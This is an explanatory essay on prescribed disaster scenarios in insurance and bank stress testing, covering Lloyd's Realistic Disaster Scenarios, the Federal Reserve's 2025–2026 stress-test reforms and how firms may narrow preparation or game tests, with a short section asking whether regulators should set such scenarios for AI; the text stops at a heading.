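# Prescribed disaster scenarios in stress testing, and whether regulators should set them for AI

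## What a prescribed disaster scenario is and how preparation can narrow

A prescribed disaster scenario is a hypothetical disaster that an authority specifies and that firms must test themselves against. Central banks prescribe recession scenarios for banks. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, prescribes hurricanes, earthquakes and cyber attacks for its syndicates, the groups of underwriters who do business there. These exercises are stress tests, which estimate or rehearse how a firm would fare in a severe hypothetical event. Prescribing the event makes firms easier to compare, but a firm that knows which disasters it must survive may prepare for those and neglect the rest. The same concern applies to any field where a regulator might start prescribing disasters, including artificial intelligence.

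Supervisors define stress testing mostly in financial terms. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2026) defines it as a method that measures the financial impact of stressing one or more factors that could severely affect an insurer. A test might therefore change a single number, such as an interest rate. The IAIS uses a separate term, scenario analysis, for work on a combination of circumstances, historical or invented. Prescribed disasters usually combine events, such as rising unemployment with falling house prices, or one storm followed by another. In *Stress testing* (2026), its guidelines for banks and their supervisors, the Basel Committee asks for scenarios that are severe but plausible and whose parts fit together.

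### From scenario to consequence

A test that estimates losses has four steps. First, the authority writes the scenario, often as a list of numbers. For its 2026 test of large banks, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, chose 10 percent unemployment, a 58 percent fall in share prices and a 39 percent fall in the price of commercial property.

A model, which is a set of formulas, then turns those numbers and the firm's own data into losses. The Federal Reserve runs its own models on data that the banks send in, while Lloyd's has its syndicates estimate their own losses. A firm that runs the model itself has some room to choose assumptions that make it look safer. It loses that room when the authority runs the model, though it can still study the model and adjust its business to suit.

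The third step is the result, which for a bank is usually its CET1 ratio. This is the bank's highest-quality capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (loans and other holdings, with riskier ones counting for more). In the 2026 US test, the combined ratio for all 32 banks fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, against a required minimum of 4.5 percent. The Basel Committee calls the pass mark the capital hurdle rate, and an authority may set it at the legal minimum or higher.

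Last comes the consequence, which may be only a report, or a limit on the business, or a capital requirement. The Prudential Regulation Authority (the PRA), which supervises British insurers, planned a recent exercise from which it would publish results for the industry as a whole and none for single firms, though what it learned about each firm could feed into its supervision. Lloyd's, in *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), sets a limit: a syndicate's estimated loss in a prescribed scenario may not exceed 80 percent of its capital plus forecast profit before reinsurance, or 30 percent after it. The Federal Reserve goes furthest. Under the formula that it restated in *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), it takes the drop in a bank's CET1 ratio from the start of the test to the lowest point, adds four quarters of planned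 dividends, and requires the bank to hold a buffer of that size. (It has frozen the buffers until 2027, so the 2026 result set no new requirement.)

A firm has a good deal to gain from projecting a smaller loss if that lets it write more insurance or hold less capital, but little to gain if its estimate is only added to an industry total.

### Estimating a loss and rehearsing a response

Some exercises produce no loss figure. In a tabletop exercise, people sit together and talk through what they would do in an emergency. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), presents these exercises as a way to generate discussion of a simulated emergency. While the exercise is running, the organisers can introduce new pieces of information, called injects, such as the failure of the backup site or a call from a journalist. The organisers learn who hesitated, which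 telephone numbers were wrong, and which decisions nobody had the authority to make.

Estimating the losses from a disaster and rehearsing the response can each miss problems that the other would reveal. An insurer may have ample capital for a cyber attack but not know whom to call on the first morning, which a loss estimate wouldn't show. It may also rehearse its crisis meeting flawlessly without discovering that the losses would make it insolvent.

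The PRA combined the two in its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test. It planned to present insurers with a sequence of adverse events over three weeks and ask them to react as they would to real ones. After each event, firms would send in a first estimate of the damage, talk to their supervisors and follow their own plans. Weeks later, they would submit better estimates and answer questions about what they had learned. The PRA accepted that the early figures would rest on shortcuts, because they do in a real crisis too. The Bank of England, of which the PRA is part, ran the live phase in May 2026, a year later than first planned. According to Insurance Times, the events ranged from cyber attacks and natural catastrophes to disruption in financial markets, and the firms did not know the scenarios in advance. An authority can therefore set the same scenario for every firm without announcing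 it beforehand, so that firms cannot prepare for those events in particular.

### Why an authority names the scenarios

The authority sets one scenario for all firms partly so that their results can be compared. If one bank tests itself against a mild recession and another against a depression, the difference between their results reveals very little about the banks. Letting banks use their own models creates the same problem. In its *Stress Testing Policy Statement* (2019), the Federal Reserve cited studies in which banks' own models often gave materially different losses for the same portfolios, and concluded that relying on those models could make firms with similar risks look different. Strictly speaking, that is an argument for a common model, but results from a common model would not be comparable either if each bank used a different scenario.

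Prescribed scenarios also make it possible to add up losses across firms. Lloyd's explains in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* that it monitors the total of all syndicates' losses in the compulsory scenarios, which are events that would affect most of the market. The total is meaningful only because every syndicate has estimated its loss from the same event, rather than from one it chose itself.

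A scenario prescribed by the authority also sets a minimum severity for the test. A firm that chooses its own disaster can choose one it would survive comfortably. Even an honest firm may do this, because people find it hard to take seriously an event that would ruin them.

None of these reasons requires firms to prepare only for the named scenarios, and supervisors do not intend them to. The Basel Committee's guidelines state that the scenarios in a bank's internal tests "should not be limited to those used in prescribed supervisory stress tests". The Committee asks banks to tailor scenarios to their own weak points and recommends reverse stress tests, in which the firm starts from a bad outcome, such as insolvency, and looks for events that would cause it. The Bank of England's PRA expects insurers to run reverse stress tests too. The Committee also asks authorities to consider whether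 one common scenario suits the whole sector or whether parts of it need their own, which would make the scenarios more relevant but the results harder to compare. All of this is guidance, and it would take evidence to show whether firms keep looking beyond the prescribed scenarios once capital or permission to grow depends on them.

### Four responses to a named scenario

A better test result can come about in several ways, and arguments about stress tests often run them together.

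Real preparation lowers the losses a firm would suffer in actual disasters without weakening it elsewhere. A bank that raises more capital after a bad stress test result has prepared in this way, since capital absorbs losses from any cause.

Preparation narrows when a firm prepares more for the prescribed scenarios and less for others. An insurer might buy extra reinsurance against the prescribed Florida hurricane and pay for it by dropping cover against floods in a country that is not in the scenarios. Its test result would accurately reflect that it is safer in Florida, but the firm as a whole may be in more danger than before.

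Gaming improves the test result without a matching improvement in real resilience. Its two main forms are window dressing and model tailoring. In window dressing, a bank temporarily changes its balance sheet around the test date, for example by selling risky assets shortly before the jump-off date (the date of the balance sheet the test starts from) and buying them back afterwards. The Federal Reserve's 2025 proposal would move the jump-off date from December 31 to September 30, so that banks' balance sheets would be final before the Fed released the scenarios for comment. In model tailoring, a firm leaves its balance sheet unchanged but adjusts the loss model so that the given scenario produces smaller losses. This is mostly a danger where firms run their own models.

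Portfolio convergence is harder to see from inside any one firm. If all the tested firms learn that the scenario assigns small losses to a certain asset, they may all buy it, and each may be acting prudently given what it knows. A later shock to that asset then damages the whole system, because firms that would have failed at different times or for different reasons get into trouble together.

The Federal Reserve described several of these dangers in a 2019 Federal Register notice explaining why it would publish more about its models but not everything. Banks could change their business in ways that altered their results without changing their risks. They could come to hold the same assets. They might also copy the Federal Reserve's models instead of building their own capacity to find and measure risk, which would create a "model monoculture" and cause firms to miss risks specific to them.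 The notice is about publishing models, but the same mechanisms apply to published scenarios. It describes what could happen and does not measure how often it does.

Firms that copy models need not be cheating. A risk manager with a small staff and a fixed budget may reasonably suppose that the central bank has thought harder about recessions than she has. The prescribed scenario also has a deadline, a template and the board's attention, which unlisted scenarios lack, so she concentrates on it. The resulting narrowing is difficult to police, because an auditor who checks the submission will find honest figures and a firm that has done everything the rule requires.

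### A worked example with six hazards

A small piece of arithmetic shows how a score can improve while safety falls. Suppose a firm faces six hazards, all equally likely. It can spend effort on each, and effort has diminishing returns: a hazard on which the firm has spent *e* units costs it

loss = 100 / (1 + *e*).

A hazard causes a loss of 100 if the firm makes no effort to prepare for it. One unit of effort reduces the loss to 50, two to 33.3, three to 25 and four to 20. The firm has twelve units. If it spreads them evenly across the six hazards, each gets two units and causes a loss of 33.3.

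Now the authority names three of the six hazards and scores the firm on its average loss in those three. The firm gets its best score by moving all its units to the named hazards. Each named hazard then has four units and a loss of 20, while each of the others has no units and a loss of 100. The firm's score improves from 33.3 to 20, but its true average loss over all six hazards rises from 33.3 to 60. This is because moving two units from an unnamed hazard to a named one reduces the loss on the named hazard by only 13.3 and increases the loss on the unnamed one by 66.7.

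That comparison assumes the firm would have spent its twelve units even without a test. Many firms would spend less, and for them a narrow test can be better than no test. A firm that would otherwise spend only three units, half a unit per hazard, has an average loss of 66.7. If the test makes it spend twelve, its average loss falls to 60, even if all twelve go to the named hazards.

| What the firm does | Average loss, three named hazards | Average loss, three other hazards | Average loss, all six |
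|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve units, spread evenly | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Twelve units, all on the named hazards | 20 | 100 | 60 |
| Three units, spread evenly | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Three units, spread evenly, plus nine more on the named hazards | 22.2 | 66.7 | 44.4 |

The break-even point is four units. The narrow test leaves a firm worse off if it would have spread more than that on its own, and better off if it would have spread less. In the last row, the firm keeps the small effort it was already making and adds the new effort to it, which gives an average loss of 44.4. Its effort is still concentrated on the named hazards, but it has taken none away from the others, so it has not narrowed by the definition above.

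This result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the named hazards are no likelier than the rest. If the authority has chosen well, and the next disaster will be a named one with probability *p*, the concentrated firm expects to lose 20*p* + 100(1 − *p*). That falls to the even spread's 33.3 only when *p* reaches five sixths. So concentrating on the named hazards leaves a firm worse off unless the authority is a very good forecaster.

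The other assumption is that effort on one hazard does nothing for any other, which is often false. If each named hazard is paired with an unnamed one, and half of the effort on either counts towards the other, the concentrated firm averages 26.7 and the evenly spread firm 25, which nearly closes the gap. Capital is an extreme case of effort that carries over, because money that a bank sets aside for a property crash can also cover losses from a fraud. Reinsurance against a particular hurricane hardly carries over. Evidence about narrowing in one industry therefore needs an account of what its firms were preparing and how specific that preparation was.

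### The question for AI

An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains advanced AI models. A deployer is an organisation that uses such a model in its own products or operations, such as a hospital that uses one to summarise patient notes or a bank that lets one handle customers' requests. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. A regulator could name some incidents in advance, such as the theft of a powerful model or a fault in a model that thousands of deployers rely on, and require companies to estimate the damage or rehearse the response. The case for this is strongest if companies now prepare little, as the three-unit firm does, and if practising for one incident helps with the next. The case is weaker if companies already prepare broadly, or if the most important incidents are ones nobody thought to list.

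## Lloyd's Realistic Disaster Scenarios

The syndicates at Lloyd's compete for business. Each has its own backers, who put up the capital and take the profits and losses. A company called a managing agent employs the syndicate's underwriters and files its returns. Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Estimates U.S. Disaster Losses at $1.91 Billion* (2001) put the number of syndicates at 108. A syndicate can manage its own business carefully and still not know that forty competitors have insured the same stretch of the Florida coast.

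Lloyd's uses its Realistic Disaster Scenarios to find out what each event would cost its syndicates. The syndicates' managing agents estimate these costs. Under the Lloyd's document *2026 Market Returns to Exposure Management and Outwards Reinsurance*, they report twice a year, on the policies in force on 1 January and 1 July. The estimates are a paper exercise, whereas the PRA's test of May 2026 was live.

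Lloyd's divides the 2026 scenarios into three groups. Every syndicate must report on the compulsory events. These include hurricanes on the Atlantic seaboard, in Florida and in the Gulf of Mexico, windstorms in Europe and Japan, and earthquakes in California, Japan and the New Madrid zone of the central United States. A British flood, terrorism and cyber attacks complete the list. The specialist events, such as a collision of aircraft, the loss of a major energy complex or a satellite failure, matter to fewer syndicates, and a syndicate reports them only if its estimated loss passes a threshold. (In 2005 it could leave one out if the loss came to less than 10 percent of its capacity before reinsurance and less than 3 percent after.)

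Each syndicate chooses the last two events, Alternatives A and B. Lloyd's asks for "two further realistic events that represent the most material accumulation risks" outside the other scenarios. An accumulation is a large number of policies that one event could hit together. A syndicate may not choose a natural hazard in a region that the list already covers, so it could not choose a second Florida hurricane. Alternatives A and B are the only scenarios in the scheme that require a syndicate to consider events Lloyd's has not chosen.

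### How the list grew

Lloyd's introduced the scenarios in the mid-1990s, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in California in 1994, according to Verisk's *Why Lloyd's underwriters need to consider casualty disaster scenarios*. By 2001 the list included an air disaster, and the Mail & Guardian reported that until the attacks of September 11, insurers had regarded two planes colliding over a major city as the worst conceivable realistic disaster scenario.

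Sax Riley, then the chairman of Lloyd's, told Reuters that the September 11 attacks were "out of science fiction" and that the industry would have to revisit how it assessed such scenarios (*Lloyd's attacks exceed worst scenarios*, Fox News). The syndicates first estimated their net loss at about £1.3 billion. The 2001 accounts put it at £1.98 billion, out of a total loss for the year of £3.11 billion (*Terror attacks take Lloyd's losses to £3bn*, The Independent). The listed collision resembled the attacks in that aircraft came down on a city, but it gave much less idea of how the claims would spread. Lloyd's says in *September 11 attacks* that the loss fell on many classes of insurance in a way the market had not envisaged, and City St George's says in *How 9/11 changed the insurance sector* that it affected nearly every line of business.

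Lloyd's responded with a scenario closer to what had happened. For a return due in November 2003, Stephen Manning, its head of risk management, had syndicates estimate their losses from a bomb in Midtown Manhattan at eleven in the morning on 15 October. A two-year overhaul of the whole scheme was already under way. *April 2004 Realistic Disaster Scenarios* (2004) lists the overhaul's main aims as more consistent returns, easier comparison between syndicates and better modelling of the market's total exposure. The 2004 list had seventeen scenarios, seven of them compulsory. Lloyd's recommended, but did not require, Alternatives A and B as a way for syndicates with few specialist risks to make up the required number.

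The 2005 list had nineteen scenarios, nine of them compulsory. One new scenario was a hurricane in the Gulf of Mexico that would cost the insurance industry $60 billion, $10 billion of it offshore. Paul Nunn, then Lloyd's head of exposure management, recalled in StrategicRISK that some people in the market said a loss of that size would never happen. Hurricane Katrina struck that August. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that catastrophes in 2005 cost $83 billion, the worst total the industry had seen.

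Nunn believed that Lloyd's result "could have been much worse" without the Gulf scenario, but he ran the programme, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The timing also counts against a large effect, because the returns were due on 8 June, less than three months before Katrina, and by then syndicates had sold many of the policies that would pay. But Lloyd's had worked on the new scenarios with groups of market experts over the previous year, so some underwriters will have known about the Gulf hurricane scenario before it reached the list. Richard Ward, a later chief executive, said in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's CEO Ward on 2011 Loss* (2012) that the system's real test came in 2005, "and it worked".

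In 2006 Lloyd's raised the Gulf hurricane scenario to $100 billion and added storms striking New York and New Jersey ($65 billion) and South Carolina ($30 billion). Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios RDS Scenario Specification 2015* (2015) lists sixteen compulsory scenarios, and there are twenty in 2026. The present cyber scenarios date from 2020. Lloyd's has sometimes added a scenario just after suffering a similar event, but the Gulf hurricane shows that it can also add one in advance, even when people object that it is far-fetched.

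### From a hurricane to a reported loss

One of the compulsory events in 2026 is a hurricane that strikes Miami-Dade County in Florida and costs the insurance industry $134 billion. Every syndicate must start from that figure and work out its own share of the loss. Manning (2005) set out the steps in *April 2005 Realistic Disaster Scenarios*.

The syndicate first identifies the property it insures in the hurricane's footprint, the area the hurricane affects. It then estimates the damage, applies its policy terms, and allows for reinsurance, which is insurance it has bought from other insurers. The figures below are for an invented syndicate that keeps its accounts in pounds.

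| Step | Meaning | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insured value | Full value of the insured property inside the footprint | £1,000m |
| Aggregate | The most the policies could pay if the storm destroyed all of it | £700m |
| Ground-up loss | Expected damage, here 10 percent of insured value | £100m |
| Gross loss | What the syndicate pays after deductibles and policy limits | £75m |
| Net loss | What remains after reinsurers pay £50m | £25m |
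| Final net loss | Net loss after reinstatement premiums | £28m |

Reinstatement premiums are payments to restore reinsurance cover that a loss has used up. The invented syndicate pays £4 million to its reinsurers and receives £1 million from insurers that it reinsures, which adds £3 million to its loss.

A syndicate can check its loss estimate against its share of the market. At $1.34 to the pound, the industry loss is £100 billion, and a gross loss of £75 million is 0.075 percent of that. If the syndicate collects 0.3 percent of the area's property insurance premiums, someone should ask why it expects to pay such a small share of the claims.

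The step from damage to gross loss leaves the most room for judgement. Manning illustrated this with a building worth 100 that the storm is expected to damage by 10 percent. The insurance contract has a deductible of 20 and pays up to 30 above it. The simplest method treats the damage as exactly 10, so the contract pays nothing. Another assumes that the storm either destroys the building, with a probability of 10 percent, or leaves it untouched. The contract then pays 30 one time in ten, so the expected loss is 3. If the damage can take any value up to 100, with small amounts more likely than large ones, the expected loss is 3.9. Averaging the payments for twenty randomly drawn amounts of damage gives 4.8.

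So two syndicates with the same contract could report 0 and 4.8 for the same hurricane, each citing a method in Lloyd's guidance. Their results were not fully comparable even though the event was prescribed, and the choice of method left room for model tailoring. Lloyd's tried to limit this by asking for a process that an outsider could audit, a record of the main assumptions, a check by a second method and approval by the managing agent's board. Syndicates still have considerable discretion. In the planning round for 2026, Lloyd's removed fixed caps on liability losses from the aviation collision scenario and let syndicates use their own methods.

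Syndicates that want a good estimate can also struggle to produce one. Lloyd's Market Association's *EMWG* records that a working group of managing agents discussed trouble running the British flood scenario in one supplier's detailed models. The workarounds used less detailed data and might distort the estimated benefit of spreading risks.

### A cyber attack on the power supply

A hurricane has a track and a wind speed, and insurers have records of earlier storms. They have far fewer past events to draw on for Business Blackout II, one of the four current cyber scenarios, in which a cyber attack causes a power cut in the United States. Lloyd's has to decide how far the outage spreads and how long it lasts. It lists harsher variants but leaves them out of the scenario that syndicates must estimate, and it expresses doubts about an outage across 36 states.

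Some cut-off like this is unavoidable, since underwriters who find a scenario absurd will probably fill in the form and learn nothing. But the choice of variant can matter more than the choice of event. Insurance for lost business often starts to pay only after a waiting period. If the wait is eight hours, a 12-hour power cut leads to four hours of claims and a 24-hour cut leads to 16, so doubling the length of the outage quadruples the insured time. A syndicate could therefore do well on the prescribed version and still be badly exposed to a slightly longer one.

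The market has misjudged what was plausible before, with the attacks of 2001 and the Gulf hurricane. Those two cases do not prove that Lloyd's is wrong about the 36 states, because people remember when doubters were mistaken but have no record of the scenarios that doubters rightly kept off the list.

Lloyd's also relies on a small number of specialist suppliers to write and model these events. According to CIR Magazine's *CyberCube launches three scenarios for Lloyd's RDS*, the analytics company CyberCube helped Lloyd's develop the cyber scenarios and sells software that syndicates can use to report on them. This saves work and makes the returns more consistent, but a mistake about how attacks spread could enter both the scenario and many of the syndicates' estimates. The Federal Reserve was worried about this kind of model monoculture.

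At the end of 2025, Lloyd's began to develop four replacement scenarios, partly because of feedback about the "appropriateness and relevance" of the current ones. During 2026, syndicates still report the old scenarios. They also estimate their losses from the new ones, once for policies in force on 1 January and once for those in force on 1 July, so that Lloyd's can compare the two sets of scenarios.

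### The limits and what they leave out

If a syndicate's economic capital assessment (the capital it must hold) and forecast profit total £100 million, Lloyd's limits its loss in a named scenario to £80 million before reinsurance and £30 million after. This hypothetical syndicate is within both limits, with losses of £75 million and £28 million. If it sold enough new policies in Miami to add £10 million to its loss before reinsurance, it would exceed the first limit by £5 million. Extra reinsurance would not help, because that limit applies to losses before reinsurance. A syndicate that expects to exceed a limit must tell Lloyd's beforehand.

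The syndicate might instead insure factories on a flood plain in a country that no scenario covers. This is often prudent, since one hurricane cannot hit both places. But if it insures a great many factories on the same plain, it has replaced one dangerous accumulation with another. Its result in the Miami scenario will be the same whether it has spread its risk or concentrated it again.

Alternatives A and B should reveal the syndicate's exposure on the flood plain. Suppose it reports the flood as Alternative A, with a loss of £95 million gross and £45 million after reinsurance. If the syndicate has its own internal model, it has broken no scenario limit, because Lloyd's exempts such syndicates from the limits on A and B. If it uses the Lloyd's Standard Model, the limits apply and it has broken both the gross and net limits. Lloyd's says the rule is stricter for syndicates that use the standard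 model because A and B better capture their specific risks.

A syndicate with its own model therefore has some incentive to let risks build up outside the list, where no fixed percentage restrains them. But the exemption also lets it name the event that worries it most and report an honest figure, because the loss from that event has no limit. Syndicates that use the standard model do face a limit on an Alternative A loss, which stops the loss from growing past it but also gives them a reason to report a milder event.

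The list is only one of several controls, and the others make it harder to hide risks outside it. Syndicates send Lloyd's tables of simulated losses from natural catastrophes worldwide, split by region, hazard and type of business, and ranging from ordinary years to very rare ones. For their capital returns, syndicates estimate the average loss and the loss expected once in 200 years, with separate figures for natural and other catastrophes. Flood cover for the factories would appear in both the tables and the estimates, and should increase the capital that the syndicate needs, whether or not a scenario names the flood. Syndicates also answer a questionnaire about what their models omit. In a sensitivity test, they increase their forecast losses from American windstorms, then increase those from their most important other natural hazard by 25 percent, to show what would happen if their models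 were too optimistic.

For a syndicate with its own model, the tail-risk limit caps total insurance claims in a one-in-500-year outcome at 135 percent of those in a one-in-200-year outcome. If the one-in-200 figure is £60 million, the one-in-500 figure can be £81 million at most. Without this limit, a syndicate could sell a lot of cover against extremely unlikely events, collecting premiums every year while barely changing its one-in-200 result. The limit applies to modelled claims from every source, so a syndicate can't avoid it by moving business away from the named events. Because the limit is a ratio, a syndicate with a larger one-in-200 loss is allowed a larger one-in-500 loss as well. A different rule, revised for 2027, applies to a syndicate without its own model. Its one-in-500 loss from modelled natural catastrophes may not exceed its capital plus profit.

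These controls probably protect against writing around the list better than A and B do. But all these controls can count only losses that somebody has modelled.

For 2027 Lloyd's will also collect a written account of each syndicate's Alternatives A and B. The syndicate must name each event and say whether it is a natural catastrophe, and it may add further explanation. Lloyd's wants to use this information in new calculations of how much non-natural catastrophes matter to each syndicate and how advanced its management of them should be. The template does not require a syndicate to show that it considered and rejected worse events. The accounts could also help Lloyd's choose compulsory scenarios, although Lloyd's does not mention this use. If twenty syndicates independently named the same event, that would be a strong reason to add it to the compulsory list.

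### Whether syndicates write around the list

The 2011 floods in Thailand caused the best-known large loss from an event outside the list. Lloyd's put its net claims at $2.2 billion, the third-largest catastrophe loss in its history according to Canadian Underwriter's *Lloyd's records third largest catastrophe loss from Thai floods* (2012). The floods, the earthquake in Japan and other disasters contributed to an overall loss of £516 million for the year (International Business Times, *Lloyds of London Suffers £516m Loss after Japan Tsunami and Thailand Floods*). A Japanese earthquake was already a compulsory scenario in 2004, but a Thai flood appears on neither the 2005 list nor the 2026 one.

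Ward told Insurance Journal that the flood losses "came as a surprise" and that most emerging markets had no catastrophe models. The simulated losses that now back up the scenarios would therefore have missed the floods too. Peter Hearn, chairman of the reinsurance broker Willis Re, said that insurers had significantly underestimated their exposures, especially the links between Thai suppliers and factories elsewhere (Insurance Journal, 2012).

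The floods also surprised insurers outside Lloyd's, and cost Japan's three largest property insurers more than the earthquake in Japan that March. Thailand's economy had grown quickly, foreign manufacturers had come to depend on it, and hardly anyone had studied the flood hazard. That is enough to explain the losses without supposing that syndicates went to Thailand because Lloyd's did not limit them there. The floods show that a list and a set of models can miss the same risk, but they are weak evidence that the list caused the oversight.

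There is even less direct evidence of gaming. Neither Lloyd's guidance from 2004 to 2027 nor the press accounts of the losses in 2001, 2005 and 2011 describe a syndicate that moved business away from the named events to stay within its limits. Gaming may still have happened, since a syndicate would be unlikely to disclose it and a shift towards unlisted risks can look like sensible diversification. Detecting it would require comparing each syndicate's exposures before and after a scenario was added to the list, to see whether business moved from the newly named region to similar regions nearby.

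Lloyd's guidance for 2027 tells syndicates to forecast the largest losses they realistically anticipate. It notes that in earlier years some may have reported the upper limit of their risk appetite, well above the business they expected to write, which would have made them look riskier than they were. They may have wanted room to grow during the year without exceeding their approved plans. That would also be a strategic use of the forecast, though it would overstate risk rather than hide it.

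Lloyd's is extending its scenarios to more risks that are hard to model. Political risks have been a specialist scenario, reported only above a threshold. In January 2026 a market panel reviewed plans for compulsory political-risk and credit scenarios and an optional one that underwriters would define, according to Lloyd's Market Association's *LMA Political Risk, Credit & Financial Contingencies Business Panel* (2026). The drafts include a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop". Lloyd's hopes the new scenarios will help it set specific limits on its appetite for these risks and reveal stresses that affect several parts of a balance sheet at once. The panel found that firms classify industries differently, which would make their estimates hard to add together.

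The change of cyber scenarios could provide some of the missing evidence on narrowing. For a year, syndicates are estimating losses on the same policies from both the old and new events. If the new events are only harsher, most syndicates' estimates should rise by roughly similar proportions. But if some syndicates have fitted their business or their models to the old events, their estimates should rise much more than those of competitors with similar customers.

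## Bank stress tests and the dispute over publishing them in advance

Unlike Lloyd's, the Federal Reserve (the Fed) runs the loss models itself, and until recently it published its scenarios but only part of what went into the models. Banks sued over the secrecy in 2024, and by September 2026 the Fed's board had voted to end most of it. One governor, Michael Barr, objected throughout that banks would game a test they could see in advance.

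### From a recession to a capital buffer

In the US test, each large bank goes through nine quarters of a hypothetical recession. Banks with large trading businesses also face a global market shock, a set of sudden price changes that the Federal Reserve applies to their trading positions. Some banks must also absorb the default of a major trading partner. For the 2026 scenarios, the Federal Reserve (2026) applies both extra tests to Bank of America and neither to American Express.

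The Fed has separate models for losses on loans, losses on trading positions, and operational losses such as fraud and lawsuits. Another model projects pre-provision net revenue, which is what a bank earns before it sets money aside for bad loans. Together they give the bank's CET1 ratio in every quarter, and the lowest ratio determines the stress capital buffer:

buffer = (starting CET1 ratio − lowest CET1 ratio) + (four quarters of planned dividends ÷ risk-weighted assets)

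The buffer cannot be less than 2.5 percent. The Fed adds the dividends separately because the test assumes that the bank pays none. The figures below are for a hypothetical bank that pays no taxes and whose risk-weighted assets stay at $400 billion.

| Item | Amount | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 capital at the start | $48bn | 12.0% |
| Pre-provision net revenue | +$14bn | +3.5% |
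| Losses on loans | −$18bn | −4.5% |
| Losses on trading and counterparties | −$8bn | −2.0% |
| CET1 capital at the lowest point | $36bn | 9.0% |
| Fall from start to lowest point | $12bn | 3.0% |
| Four quarters of planned dividends | $2bn | 0.5% |
| Stress capital buffer | $14bn | 3.5% |

The bank must hold the ordinary minimum of 4.5 percent plus its buffer of 3.5 percent, for a total of 8 percent, or $32 billion. (The very largest banks add a surcharge.) If the bank falls short, it faces limits on payments to shareholders and on executives' bonuses, as American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks* explains. This bank has $48 billion, $16 billion more than it needs. Supervisors call this voluntary excess a management buffer.

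Now suppose the bank swaps some securities, just before the jump-off date, for others with the same risk weight but $2 billion less in projected losses under the models. Its lowest ratio rises to 9.5 percent and its buffer falls to 3 percent. The bank can swap the securities back a week later, which returns it to the same risks as before but leaves its required capital $2 billion lower.

The 2.5 percent floor limits this kind of window dressing. In the 2026 test, the combined ratio of all the banks fell by 1.6 percentage points. A bank with that fall and the invented bank's dividends would get 2.1 percent from the formula, but the floor would raise its buffer to 2.5 percent, so it would gain nothing by improving its result further. Banks with large projected losses have the strongest temptation, and an understated buffer would also do the most damage at those banks.

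In the European Union, the European Banking Authority sets a common scenario and a detailed method, and each bank projects its losses with its own models. The method restricts what banks can assume. For example, a bank must assume that its balance sheet keeps the same size and mix throughout, so it cannot project that shrinking would protect its capital. Supervisors then challenge the projections and use the results to help decide how much extra capital they expect the bank to hold. Because they use their own models, European banks have some room to tailor them to the test, while American banks can improve their results only by changing their balance sheets.

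### From the lawsuit to the 2026 test

The Fed announced in December 2024 that it would revise the test. That same month, associations representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued it for more transparency and a say in the rules, according to Bao (鲍) in the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. The associations complained that opaque models had produced volatile and sometimes unjust results (Hintze, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed with much of the complaint. In a statement quoted in FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*, she regretted that the board had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable".

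The board first addressed volatility, proposing in April 2025 to base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. Barr voted against the proposal. Adriana Kugler, then also a governor, voted for it but worried that averaging would base a bank's requirement partly on outdated information, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*.

The proposals on disclosure followed on 24 October 2025. In a memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), Federal Reserve staff asked the board to publish the models for comment, along with guides for more of the scenario variables. A guide is a rule for how a variable such as unemployment should move in a severe recession. In a speech published eight days earlier (Federal Reserve, 2025), Bowman said the board would also disclose the macroeconomic model behind the variables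 that have no guide, and the reasoning used to set the severity of the market shock.

On the same day, the Fed published its proposed scenarios for the 2026 test and gave the public until 1 December to comment (RegReport, *Fed opens stress tests to public comment*, 2025). The final scenarios, published on 4 February 2026, were much the same. PwC's *Fed stress test scenarios and SCB freeze* (2026) lists two targeted changes to the market shock, one of which made some commodity shocks milder, including the oil shock.

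The board also voted that day to leave every bank's existing buffer in place until 2027 so that it could consider public comments before calculating new ones. It ran the 2026 test mostly with the previous year's models. Barr (2026) dissented from both decisions, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the freeze left buffers at outdated levels and that the few changes to the models had made the test weaker. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined fall in capital in the June results was the smallest since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

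### The final rules

On 30 September 2026 the board adopted the reforms by six votes to one, with Barr against. Bao reports that the two final rules stay close to the 2025 proposals. The Fed will ask for comment every year on its scenarios and on material changes to its models. In a joint letter on the proposal, SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, and other industry associations had asked the Fed to go further by seeking comment on every model change and writing its disclosure commitments into the regulation. The board has already invited comments on one further change, a revised model of banks' noninterest income.

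Banks with large trading books will face two global market shocks each year, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss. This makes it harder to hedge against the test. Suppose a trading position loses $6 billion in the first shock and $4 billion in the second, and the bank buys a hedge that earns $3 billion in the first and loses $2 billion in the second. With only the first shock, the hedge would halve the loss. With both, the losses become $3 billion and $6 billion, so the bank's counted loss is still $6 billion. The bank can look for a hedge that works in both shocks, but such a hedge is also more likely to protect it in a real crisis.

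Averaging begins in 2028, so that it draws only on models that the public has had a chance to comment on. The board expects its changes to cut the year-to-year volatility of requirements by about half, and simple arithmetic gives the same answer for averaging alone. Call a bank's result in year *t* *x*ₜ. Without averaging, the buffer changes from one year to the next by *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁. With averaging it changes by

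(*x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁)/2 − (*x*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ₋₂)/2 = (*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₂)/2.

If results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is exactly half as large. The drawback is the delay that worried Kugler, because only half of any increase in risk reaches the buffer in the first year.

Averaging does little to prevent gaming. If the invented bank uses window dressing to cut its result by half a point for one year, its buffer falls by a quarter of a point for two years, so the total benefit is the same as without averaging.

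### The case for publishing

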